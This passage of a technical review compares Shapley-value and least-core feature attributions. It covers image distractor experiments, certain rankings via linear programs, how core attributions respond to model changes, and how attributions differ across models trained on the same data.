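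They chose pictures in which the marker raised the cat score in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones. On average, the marker added 0.351 to the score in the 20% of sampled contexts with the lowest cat scores and subtracted 0.373 in the 20% with the highest.

The Shapley value gave the marker more credit than the least core in most pictures. Patches at least 40% covered by the marker received an average of 0.220 from the Shapley value and 0.041 from the least core. For a second network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the averages were 0.419 from the Shapley value and −0.221 from the least core.

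These figures are averages over separate patches, whereas the theorem treats the marker as one player. When Nagarajan and colleagues merged the patches for the Shapley value, the Shapley value's average lead over the least core was 0.138 for ResNet-50 and 0.703 for ViT-B/16.

They also replaced the Shapley value with averages that include each non-marker patch with probability p, which makes contexts larger as p rises. For ResNet-50, the gap fell from 0.457 at p = 0.2 to −0.145 at p = 0.8, so an average concentrated on nearly complete pictures can credit the marker less than the least core does. Much of the extra credit the Shapley value gives the marker comes from how much weight it gives small contexts.

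### Distractors in natural images

A second experiment used Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people judged whether the visual features a network associates with each class are part of the main object. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for regions outside the main object that raised the class score in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones. They found 354 such regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16. They divided each image into 49 patches.

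As controls, they took 200 randomly placed regions per network that affected the score but did not show this reversal. The table gives each region's total credit, averaged over regions:

| Network | Region | Shapley value | Least core | Mean gap | Shapley value higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Distractor | 2.338 | 1.262 | 1.076 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Control | 0.614 | 0.838 | −0.224 | 33.1% |
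| ViT-B/16 | Distractor | 2.177 | 1.645 | 0.532 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Control | 1.810 | 1.959 | −0.149 | 40.5% |

In one picture of a stove, adding the fire to a context that already showed the stove's frame lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was still 3.60, compared with a least core attribution of 0.85.

The controls make it unlikely that the Shapley value simply gives more credit to any region that matters. But the comparison is imperfect because Nagarajan and colleagues used different criteria to select the two kinds of region.

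The experiments also do not check the claim about every least-core attribution. For the natural images, Nagarajan and colleagues computed one attribution per image, the minimum-norm solution for a sample of coalitions. For the marker, they solved a sampled linear program and did not say how they chose among its solutions. Even if one least-core attribution gives the region less than the Shapley value does, another might give it more. Ruling that out would require maximising x(D) over the whole least core.

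The sampled programs probably also left out the one constraint the theorem depends on. They included the empty set, the full image and random sets of patches, but did not deliberately include C, the image without the distractor. With 49 patches, a random draw has a 1 in 2⁴⁹ chance of being C. Sampling guarantees only that the solution probably satisfies the constraints for most coalitions, as Benmerzoug and Delgado (2023) explain in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, so it may violate the one for C. Because the sampled program has fewer constraints than the full one, its ε can be too low but not too high. An ε that is too low would make the bound look tighter than it is.

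The distractors received positive credit on average (1.262 and 1.645), which is a reason to take this seriously. If a region lowers the complete image's score, the true least core can give it positive credit only if ε* is larger than that drop. So in many images, either ε* was that large, the computed attribution broke the constraint on C, or the region did not lower the complete image's score. The distractors were selected by testing sampled strong contexts, which does not quite match the theorem's definition. Nagarajan and colleagues do not report ε* for these images, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

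The results also do not show that the two networks agree about a given image. Nagarajan and colleagues ran the selection separately for each network, which gave different sets of distractors. They then compared only the averages. Both networks could show a positive mean gap even if they gave the same region very different credits.

### Rankings that every least-core attribution shares

In a game small enough to list every coalition, a linear program can test a ranking exactly. To find out whether feature i outranks feature j throughout the least core, first compute ε*, then minimise

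xᵢ − xⱼ

subject to x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε* for every proper coalition S. If the minimum is positive, i gets more credit than j in every least-core attribution. If it is zero, i never gets less but can tie. If it is negative, some least-core attribution puts j ahead, and running the program with i and j swapped shows whether they all do. Replacing ε* with 0 tests the core instead, provided the core is not empty.

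In the six-feature game, a useful feature receives at least 6 and a harmful one at most 5, so every useful feature ranks above every harmful one in every least-core attribution. This settles eight of the 15 pairwise comparisons. The other seven, between two useful or two harmful features, remain uncertain. For example, the feature that contributes 14 can receive anywhere from 38 more to 22 less than the one that contributes 6. The nucleolus orders the useful features by their contributions, but that order results from choosing the nucleolus and doesn't hold throughout the least core.

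Sometimes we can compare stability bands instead of solving the program. If i's lowest credit is above j's highest, then i always outranks j. In the retail model, unit cost has a least-core band of 0.395 to 0.496, and no other feature can receive more than 0.218, so unit cost always ranks first. It also ranks first by absolute size, since the most negative credit any feature can receive is −0.296, for margin.

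Overlapping bands settle the question only in some games. In a convex game, adding i first and j last gives a core attribution with i at its minimum and j at its maximum, so if the bands overlap by more than a point, the core does not fix the order. The ratings and storage bands in the phone model are an example. In other games, the credits may be unable to reach those extremes together. Take the model

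60(x₁x₃ + x₁x₄ − x₁x₃x₄) + 40x₁x₂x₃x₄

at the input (1, 1, 1, 1) with baseline 0. Features 1 and 3 are worth 60 together, as are features 1 and 4, and all four are worth 100. Feature 1 can receive 20 to 100 in the core and feature 2 can receive 0 to 40, so their bands overlap. But adding the constraints on {1, 3} and {1, 4} gives 2x₁ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 120, and subtracting x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 100 leaves x₁ − x₂ ≥ 20. Feature 1 always outranks feature 2 by at least 20.

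In the retail model, the bands for store (0.153 to 0.218) and unit price (0.135 to 0.183) also overlap. That game is not convex, so checking whether their order is the same throughout the least core requires solving the linear program. Delbianco and Tohmé computed all 15 bands, with two linear programs each, in about six seconds. At that pace, the 210 programs needed to test every ordered pair would take under a minute. This method is infeasible for an image with 49 patches, which has more than 500 trillion coalitions.

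Decision analysts use the same test to compare options when many scoring rules fit a person's stated preferences. In *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression*, Corrente, Greco and Zappalà (2024) call a preference necessary if it holds under every compatible rule and possible if it holds under at least one. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) extends the idea to sets of options. To compare two groups of features A and B in the same way, we minimise x(A) − x(B) over the least core.

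### What an undecided pair means

The comparisons that hold in every attribution form a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of features and leaves others open. The ranking is consistent because if i always outranks j and j always outranks k, then i always outranks k. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) shows such rankings as diagrams, with an arrow from one feature to another only where the order is certain. Its comparisons must hold across many accurate models, rather than across the least core of one model.

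If two features have no certain order, this means only that the least-core constraints allow either order. The features may still differ in importance. For example, the useful features that contribute 6 and 14 have no certain order, and one can receive more than seven times the other's credit. Laberge and colleagues suggest that readers could treat such features as equally important and use background knowledge to choose between them, but that would be misleading for the least core. A chart that ranks such features anyway relies on its selector, so a defense of the ranking has to include a reason for choosing that selector.

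## How does a core attribution respond to a small change in the model?

If retraining a model changes no coalition's worth by more than δ, each Shapley credit changes by at most 2δ, however many features there are. A core attribution can change much more. It can also give a feature less credit even when some coalitions containing that feature have gained worth and none have lost any.

### Bounds on the Shapley value and ε*

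A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of its marginal contributions v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Each worth changes by at most δ, so each marginal contribution, and therefore the Shapley value, changes by at most 2δ.

The least-core value ε* has the same bound. Some attribution has a largest excess of ε* in the old game. The new total differs from the old one by at most δ, and we can spread that difference equally over the features. Each proper coalition's credit then changes by less than δ and its worth by at most δ, so its excess grows by less than 2δ. The new ε* is therefore less than 2δ above the old one. Swapping the two games shows that it is also less than 2δ below.

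### The least core moves continuously

Kera and colleagues find the least core by solving a linear program with the constraints x(N) = v(N) and, for every proper coalition S, x(S) + ε ≥ v(S). The worths appear only on the right-hand side. The left-hand side depends only on which features belong to which coalitions, so it is the same for every model with n features.

Alan Hoffman proved in 1952 that if a point violates constraints in a linear system by at most r, its distance from the set of solutions is at most a constant times r, and the constant depends only on the system's left-hand side. In 1969, David Walkup and Roger Wets extended the idea by studying how solution sets move as the right-hand side changes.

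The theorem applies to any attribution x in the old least core. In the new least core, S must receive at least its new worth minus the new ε*. Its worth rose by at most δ and ε* fell by at most 2δ, so x violates this constraint by at most 3δ. The sum of x also differs from the new total by at most δ. Some attribution in the new least core therefore lies within 3Hδ of x, where H is Hoffman's constant for n features. The same argument works in reverse, so the whole set moves by at most 3Hδ. The argument also works if ε* must be at least 0.

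The core has no such guarantee, since a small change can empty it. While it stays non-empty, Hoffman's theorem limits its movement in the same way. If v(N) stays the same and no proper coalition gains worth, every attribution in the core remains there. *A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form* (2022) lists this property, called antimonotonicity, among the core's axioms.

### How large the constant can be

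*Lipschitz Continuous Allocations for Optimization Games* (Kumabe and Yoshida, 2024) gives an example in which the total change in the core allocation grows with the number of players. An odd number of players stand in a line, and each neighbouring pair can produce 1. A coalition is worth the most it can produce when each player joins at most one pair. The only core allocation gives 1 to every player in an even position. If the pairs at the two ends produce 0 instead, the only core allocation gives 1 to every player in an odd position except the two end players. With five players, the allocation changes from (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

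The credits change by n − 2 in total, although only two pairs changed, by 1 each. No rule that picks from the core can avoid this, because each game has only one core allocation. No single player's credit changes by more than 1, so the total grows with n because more players are affected.

A single feature's credit can also change by many times δ. In a game with five features and v(N) = 100, suppose the coalitions {1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3, 4} are worth 20, 40, 40 and 60, each one's complement is worth the rest of the 100, and all other proper coalitions are worth 0. Each of these four coalitions and its complement are together worth v(N), so the core fixes the total credit of each. The only core attribution gives every feature 20.

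If the four worths change to 21, 39, 41 and 59, and the complements change to match, feature 1 must receive 21. Feature 2 then receives 39 − 21 = 18, feature 3 receives 41 − 18 = 23, feature 4 receives 59 − 21 − 23 = 15, and feature 5 receives the remaining 23. No worth changed by more than 1, but feature 4's core attribution fell by 5, while its Shapley value fell by only 0.17.

The errors accumulate because each coalition's equation passes on the errors of earlier ones. As features are added, the largest change in a credit, in multiples of δ, follows the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. One credit can change by 55δ with 10 features and by 6,765δ with 20. Switching to the least core or to another selector does not help, because ε* is 0 both before and after the model changes, so the least core equals the core, which is a single point.

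This game is contrived, since most of its coalitions are worth nothing, and such amplification cannot occur in some common kinds of game. If the game is convex both before and after retraining, every corner of its core consists of marginal contributions, which change by at most 2δ. Every core attribution is a weighted average of corners, and applying the same weights to the new corners gives a new core attribution in which each feature's credit differs by at most 2δ. If features interact only in pairs, as in a linear model's explained-variance game, the nucleolus equals the Shapley value, so each feature's credit under it also changes by at most 2δ.

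Kumabe and Yoshida limit the movement by relaxing the core's constraints. For games like the line of players, they construct an allocation that guarantees each coalition only slightly less than half its worth. The total change in credit per unit of change in the pairs' values then stays within a bound that does not depend on the number of players, n. By the same measure, the Shapley value's change can grow at least as fast as log n in some of these games, but it is at most 2 per unit in another class, where players share the cost of a network.

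### Continuous selectors and a solver's jumps

A continuous least core does not guarantee a continuous attribution, because the selector could pick points far apart from two nearly identical sets. The nucleolus and the minimum-norm least core never do this. The table shows both for the three-feature example when only v(12) changes:

| v(12) | ε* | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Minimum-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
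| 55 | −22.5 | (42.5, 32.5, 25) | (47.5, 30, 22.5) | (40, 37.5, 22.5) |
| 60 | −20 | (43.3, 33.3, 23.3) | (50, 30, 20) | (40, 40, 20) |
| 65 | −17.5 | (44.2, 34.2, 21.7) | (51.25, 31.25, 17.5) | (41.25, 41.25, 17.5) |

David Schmeidler's 1969 article introducing the nucleolus showed that it is continuous, as *The nucleolus of large majority games* notes. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1971 that it is also piecewise linear in the worths, because coalitions can be ranked by excess in only finitely many ways, and for each ranking the nucleolus solves a fixed set of linear equations. The example happens to lie where two linear pieces meet. When v(12) is below 60, feature 1 gains 0.5 for each unit added to v(12), and feature 2 gains nothing. Above 60, they gain 0.25 each.

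The minimum-norm least core is the point of the least core nearest the origin. It changes continuously with the coalitions' worths because the least core does. It is also piecewise linear in the worths, because the nearest point on each face of the least core is a linear function of them. The entropic least core is smoother, with no kinks at any positive temperature.

A corner returned by a linear-programming solver can jump. Consider two models with four yes-or-no inputs, again at the input (1, 1, 1, 1) with baseline 0:

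Model A: 70.1x₁x₂ + 70x₁x₃ − 50.1x₁x₂x₃ + 10x₁x₂x₃x₄

Model B: 70x₁x₂ + 70.1x₁x₃ − 50.1x₁x₂x₃ + 10x₁x₂x₃x₄

No coalition's worth differs by more than 0.1 between the two games. In both, ε* is −5, feature 4 must receive 5, and features 2 and 3 can each receive anything from 5 to about 20.

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner. One textbook version keeps four coalitions at the same excess, beginning with the four single features. At each step it brings in the most under-credited coalition and removes one of the others, choosing the first on its list if several could go. In model A, {1, 2} comes in first because its excess is 0.1 above that of {1, 3}. In model B, {1, 3} comes in first. The method then brings in {1, 2, 3} and stops, but at different corners:

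| Rule | Model A | Model B | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's corner | (70.1, 5, 19.9, 5) | (70.1, 19.9, 5, 5) | 14.9 |
| Minimum-norm | (55.1, 20, 19.9, 5) | (55.1, 19.9, 20, 5) | 0.1 |
| Nucleolus | (70.05, 12.5, 12.45, 5) | (70.05, 12.45, 12.5, 5) | 0.05 |
| Shapley value | (55.85, 20.85, 20.8, 2.5) | (55.85, 20.8, 20.85, 2.5) | 0.05 |

If the models differed by only 0.001, the jump would still be almost 15. Anyone who compares the corners of the core that a solver returns for retrained models could therefore mistake an effect of the solver for a difference between the models.

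### A feature can lose credit when its coalitions gain worth

Suppose the only effect of retraining is to raise the value of some coalitions containing feature i. It seems natural to expect that i will not lose credit. The Shapley value guarantees this because none of i's marginal contributions has fallen. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, calls a rule strongly monotonic if a feature never loses credit when none of its marginal contributions falls, and proves that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property.

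Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, proved that with five or more players, no rule that always picks from a non-empty core can give even the first, weaker guarantee. In his example, the key coalitions are worth

v(35) = 3, v(123) = 3, v(134) = 9, v(245) = 9, v(1245) = 9 and v(N) = 11.

Any other coalition is worth as much as the most valuable of these inside it, or 0 if it contains none.

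The first four coalitions contain feature 3 three times and every other feature twice. The credits of these coalitions therefore add up to 2 × 11 + x₃, which must be at least their total worth of 24, so x₃ is at least 2. But {1, 2, 4, 5} must receive at least 9, which leaves at most 2 of the total 11 for feature 3. So x₃ = 2, and each of the first four coalitions receives exactly its worth. These four equations determine the other credits.

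Now raise both v(1245) and v(N) to 12. The same argument gives x₃ = 0 and again a single core attribution:

| Feature | Core credit before | Core credit after | Change in Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.35 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | +0.35 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | +0.35 |

Features 2 and 4 both lose credit, even though they belong to both coalitions that gained worth. Feature 3 gets nothing because {1, 2, 4, 5} now produces the whole output without it. Feature 5 must then receive the full 3 that {3, 5} is worth. With that credit going to feature 5, the constraint for {2, 4, 5} requires only 6 in total for features 2 and 4, which previously received 8.

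Housman and Clark (1998) extended the impossibility to four players in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*. They also showed that four is the minimum, since infinitely many core rules satisfy the guarantee for three players.

Young's example uses games with one-point cores, which are rare and fragile, but Izquierdo and Rafels prove the four-player result with larger cores in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*. In one game of their type, the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4} are worth 4, {1, 4} and {2, 3} are worth 3, every group of three is worth 4, and all four features together are worth 8. Single features and the other two pairs are worth 0.

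Suppose retraining raises v(123) to 8. Feature 4 must then receive 0, so feature 2 must receive at least 4 to satisfy {2, 4}, and feature 1 at least 3 to satisfy {1, 4}. That leaves at most 1 for feature 3. Raising v(124), v(134) or v(234) to 8 instead limits feature 4, 1 or 2 to at most 1 in the same way. Before retraining, the four credits added up to 8, so at least one feature had 2 or more. Whichever core attribution a rule selects, one of these four changes will therefore cut some feature's credit by at least half, even though the coalition whose worth rose includes that feature.

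The argument also holds under small changes. If v(N) is 8.5 in every game, ε* is −0.25 both before and after the change, so each core has a margin. Each of the four limits rises from 1 to 2, and their sum is still less than 8.5.

Reporting a set of attributions doesn't solve the problem. Izquierdo and Rafels require that, for every attribution in the old set, the new set contain one that gives each member of the improved coalition at least as much. With four or more players, no non-empty set chosen from the core always meets this condition, so the least core fails it too. Arin (2010), in *Monotonic core solutions*, considers a weaker condition, which applies only if the old and new cores each contain an attribution such that the feature would not lose credit moving from one to the other. No core rule always satisfies that condition either.

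### Losing credit when only the total rises

Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1974 that a player's credit under the nucleolus can fall even when the only change is an increase in v(N). Britvin and Tarashnina recalculated his nine-player example in *On Monotonicity of the SM-nucleolus and the α-nucleolus*. When v(N) is 12, the nucleolus gives players 4, 5 and 6 a credit of 2 each and the other six players 1 each. Raising v(N) to 13 increases the credit of players 4 and 5 to about 2.22 each and that of the six players who had 1 to about 1.11 each, but reduces player 6's credit to about 1.89.

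Twelve coalitions have the largest excess, including {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5} and {4, 5, 6}. The nucleolus gives each of them an extra 1/3. Players 1, 2 and 3 gain 1/9 each, so players 4 and 5 must each gain 2/9 to bring the gains of {1, 4} and {1, 5} up to 1/3. Players 4 and 5 then gain 4/9 together, but {4, 5, 6} gains only 3/9 in total, so player 6 loses 1/9. The core is empty in Britvin and Tarashnina's published version, but lowering the worths of the twelve coalitions by 3 gives the same credits and a non-empty core before and after the change.

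According to Izquierdo and Rafels, Toru Hokari found in 2000 that the nucleolus can fail in this way even in convex games with four players, so the failure can also occur in models without negative interactions.

The minimum-norm core attribution can fail with only three features. Hougaard, Keiding and Østerdal (2002), in *Monotonicity of Social Optima With Respect to Participation Constraints*, prove this for every rule that maximises a fixed, smooth and strictly concave function over the core, and minimising the sum of squares is such a rule. Following their construction, take the model

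25x₂ + 25x₃ + 50x₁x₂ + 50x₁x₃ − 50x₁x₂x₃

at the input (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0. Its output is 100, and its only core attribution is (50, 25, 25). If retraining changes the last coefficient to −40, the output rises to 110 and no other worth changes. Features 2 and 3 may now receive up to 35 each, and the rule raises them that far because it favours equal credits. Feature 1 is left with 40, so it loses 10 although the total rose by 10. (If ε* may be negative, the least core here contains only (50, 30, 30), and feature 1 loses nothing.)

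Not everyone considers such a fall a defect. *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions* (2010) describes a four-player economic setting in which requiring that nobody lose when the total rises is unappealing. The fall in Young's example also has a clear arithmetical cause. But someone who compares attributions before and after retraining will probably take a drop in a feature's credit to mean that the model relies on it less, and core attributions do not support that inference. Izquierdo and Rafels report that Michael Maschler, who co-invented the least core, wrote that anyone who considers monotonicity essential "should sometimes discard the core".

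### Weaker guarantees that survive

In convex games, a core attribution can be monotonic, because the Shapley value is monotonic and lies in the core. With the minimum-norm core attribution, if the worth of one coalition rises and the game stays convex, none of the coalition's members loses credit, according to Hougaard and colleagues. *Coalitional games* (2012) shows that monotonic core rules also exist for games that have a non-empty core and a veto player, meaning a player without whom every coalition is worth 0. A feature is a veto player if the model's output is 0 whenever that feature is absent.

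Suppose only v(S) rises, for one proper coalition S, and the core stays non-empty. Then the total credit that the minimum-norm core attribution gives S cannot fall, though a member's credit can. If the old attribution already gives S its new worth, it still has the smallest norm in the core, so nothing changes. Otherwise S must receive more than before. The nucleolus has the same property, even when the core is empty. *A weak monotonicity property of the nucleolus* (1991) proposed a weaker form of monotonicity of this kind. The Shapley value also satisfies it, because strong monotonicity implies it, as *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out. In a second nine-player example from Britvin and Tarashnina, the worth of {4, 7} rises from 2 to 7. The pair's total under the nucleolus rises from 3 to 3.88, but player 4's credit falls from 2 to 1.81.

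If only v(N) rises, no feature's credit falls under the per capita nucleolus, a variant of the nucleolus that compares coalitions by their excess per member. When v(N) rises by t, adding t/n to every credit lowers every coalition's excess per member by t/n. The comparison between coalitions stays the same, so the new per capita nucleolus gives every feature an equal share of the increase. *Aggregate monotonic stable single‐valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) proves that a core rule can combine this kind of guarantee with equal treatment of identical players and zero credit for players who contribute nothing.

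The protection does not extend to changes in the values of other coalitions. In a six-player convex game from Arin, v(N) rises from 10 to 12 and v(12345) from 4 to 8. Player 1 belongs to both coalitions, but its credit under the per capita nucleolus falls from 5 to about 4.1. Retraining would rarely change v(N) alone, because the new model would have to give the same output as the old one whenever any feature is absent.

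### A different axiom called monotonicity

Li and colleagues prove a much weaker monotonicity axiom for the minimum-norm least core. It applies to a single game and restricts only the sign of a credit, so it does not limit how credit changes between models. In Young's example, feature 4 never lowers any coalition's worth, either before or after the change, so the axiom requires only that its credit not be negative. Its credits of 7 and 6 both satisfy this.

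## How far do models trained on the same data differ in their attributions?

Retraining on the same data can leave every attribution unchanged or reverse the order of the most important features, depending mainly on the kind of model and how closely its features duplicate each other. The main experiments on this question measured Shapley-type or gradient attributions, not core attributions. They are still relevant to the core because two models with different Shapley values must have different games, and every core attribution is computed from the game.

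### What can change when the data stay fixed

A neural network starts from random weights and is trained on random batches of the data, often with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Boosted trees and random forests may sample rows or columns at random. People also choose the hyperparameters, such as how strongly to penalise large coefficients, and the model class, such as trees or a linear model.

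Not every model has all these sources of variation. The networks in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) train on the full dataset at every step, so only the initial weights and dropout can differ between runs. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, points out that logistic regression with an L2 penalty (on squared coefficients) has a single best solution for a given dataset and penalty strength. Boosted trees are also deterministic unless they sample rows or columns. Without such sampling, a new random seed changes neither model, so the game and its core stay the same.

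### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how very different models can be equally accurate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici turned the idea into a definition in 2019. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose loss is close to the lowest achievable:

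R(τ) = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + τ },

where L* is the lowest loss in the class and τ is a chosen tolerance. Some papers set the tolerance as a percentage of L* instead.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici used the set of accurate models to find the least and the most that such a model could rely on a given feature. In 2020 Jiayun Dong and Rudin mapped the importances of all the features together as a cloud of points, one for each accurate model. Laberge and colleagues continued this work with their partial rankings.

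For most model classes, the set of accurate models is far too large to list. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024) cites a count of more than 9 × 10²⁰ decision trees of depth four on just ten yes-or-no features. Researchers therefore usually train a pool of models and keep the accurate ones. The pool contains only models that ordinary training reaches, so attributions can vary more across the whole set than within the pool.

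### Separating the model from the estimator

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random samples, can give different attributions even for the same model and input.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured how much attributions vary from estimation noise and from retraining the model, using a breast cancer dataset with 30 features (435 pairs). They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value and called a pair unstable if its order reversed in more than 10% of comparisons between runs. When they explained one neural network 20 times, 47 pairs were unstable with 50 background rows per run, and 18 with 200 rows. Across 20 separately trained networks, 380 pairs (87%) were unstable, so estimation noise explains little of the disagreement between networks.

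The 87% probably overstates the effect of retraining, because each seed also changed the split between training and test rows. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues found 102 unstable pairs (23%) with a fixed split, compared with 162 (37%) when the split varied.

### Random training of neural networks

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, compared sources of randomness in training. On three tabular and two image datasets, they trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in initial weights, only in data order, only in dropout, or in all three. They used four attribution methods to measure how many of the most relevant features two accurate networks had in common when both predicted the same class for an input.

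On the tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally shared the fewest features. Varying initial weights, data order and dropout together gave similarly low overlap, while data order or dropout alone mattered less. On images, the three sources differed less in their effects. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement may be more likely on images because the top 10% of a colour picture covers about 307 values. But two random selections of a tenth of the features share a tenth of their members on average, however many features there are, so the number of values alone cannot explain the difference.

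Selecting only the most accurate networks made their explanations agree little more. On images, the overlap hardly changed as the accuracy tolerance rose from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. The number of accurate models (the size of the Rashomon set) was also a poor predictor of disagreement. On the tabular data, pools of networks with different initial weights usually had the smallest Rashomon sets but disagreed most about both predictions and attributions.

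A model's prediction determines v(N), the total credit to be divided. On up to half the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at least two accurate networks disagreed about the class. For those pictures, v(N) differs between models regardless of the values of the smaller coalitions.

Some networks give much more consistent attributions. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across seeds using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On data from elite football, the average correlation was 0.909 for a neural network and 0.990 for a random forest.

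### The penalty strength can choose the genes

Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Each of 100 data splits had 100 models, which differed only in penalty strength.

Strongly and weakly penalised models differed by 0.21 percentage points in mean accuracy, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised models. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. A likely reason is that a strong L2 penalty spreads weight over correlated genes, whereas a weak one lets the model put more weight on some of them.

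These differences are systematic, so repeating the training with new seeds would not reveal them. In the same study, boosted trees trained with different seeds mostly shared one explanation. Most of the neural networks agreed too, but a minority gave attributions with the opposite signs. Those attributions explained the raw score of one class. A two-class network's prediction depends only on the difference between its scores, so it can lower both and still predict the same class. Some of the reversals may therefore come from the choice of output to explain.

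### Models that agree on the class but not on the reasons

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared four kinds of tree model and logistic regression on 24 datasets, ranking the features of each test case by SHAP value and using only cases that all five models put in the same class. The rank correlation between two models was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression.

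A further experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks agreed with each other only slightly more than either agreed with a different kind of model.

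The disagreements often involve the top features. Thackshanaramana compared XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, with logistic regression on 200 people from a census dataset for whom both models predicted the same income class. For 99.5% of them, the models' top three features were not all the same. XGBoost's top features were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age.

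Part of this gap may have causes other than equally accurate models having different games. The models had to agree only on the class, so their predicted probabilities could differ widely. Logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy and XGBoost 82.7%, which is a large difference for models in the same Rashomon set. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and the two can fill in absent features differently. When Thackshanaramana applied LIME to every model on five of the datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement was 0.078, compared with 0.261 in the main study. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, but using one explainer for all the models may also have reduced it.

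Thackshanaramana also trained XGBoost with different seeds on the same split, found a rank correlation of exactly 1, and concluded that training randomness explains none of the gap. The test probably does not support that conclusion. XGBoost does not sample rows or columns with the default settings used in the study, so the models with different seeds were probably identical.

### Why boosting can favour the feature it chooses first

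Gradient boosting builds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this gives a lasting advantage to whichever of several correlated features is chosen first. If two features carry almost the same signal, a tiny difference decides which one the first tree uses. That tree removes much of the signal they share, which leaves less for the other feature to explain.

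A simplified version of boosting, with straight lines instead of trees, shows how a tiny difference can become a large one. Let features A and B each have variance 1 and correlation ρ. At each step, the procedure slightly raises the coefficient of whichever feature has the larger covariance with the remaining error. Suppose A's covariance is larger by d at the start. Raising A's coefficient by s lowers A's covariance by s and B's by ρs, so B catches up only when

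s = d / (1 − ρ).

If d is 0.01 and ρ is 0.98, A's coefficient reaches 0.5 before the procedure first chooses B, provided there is that much signal to fit. From then on, the two coefficients rise together, and the gap between them stays the same.

Caraker and colleagues make the stronger claim that the advantage grows as trees are added. They simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. In a single model, the top feature's share of its group's importance rose steadily with the number of trees. When they divided the same number of trees among independent models and averaged the SHAP values, the share stayed flat. The second result is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because averaging evens out any independent variation, whatever its cause.

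They also found that a single model with about 15,000 trees had less stable rankings than an ordinary tuned model, even when the features were uncorrelated. In that case, its stability was 0.955, compared with 0.972 for the tuned model. The large model also predicted less accurately, so overfitting may account for some of its instability.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues derive that boosting should use the first-chosen feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the others in its group, or 5.3 times as often when the correlation ρ is 0.9. In their simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. For trees of depth three, it barely changed with the correlation.

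### Averaging over models

The proposed remedy, called DASH, averages attributions over independently trained models. It trains 200 XGBoost models with random hyperparameters and keeps the accurate ones. From these it selects up to 30 that use the features differently, and then averages their SHAP values. Caraker and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 50 times on a fixed split of each of three real datasets. The table shows the mean rank correlation between repetitions:

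| Dataset (features) | One tuned model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (30) | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors (81) | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing (8) | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The single model was the best of 30 hyperparameter settings, so its instability reflects changes in both the chosen settings and the seed. Most of the gain in stability seems to come from averaging over independent models. On simulated linear data with a correlation of 0.9, a plain average over seeds and DASH both had a stability of 0.977.

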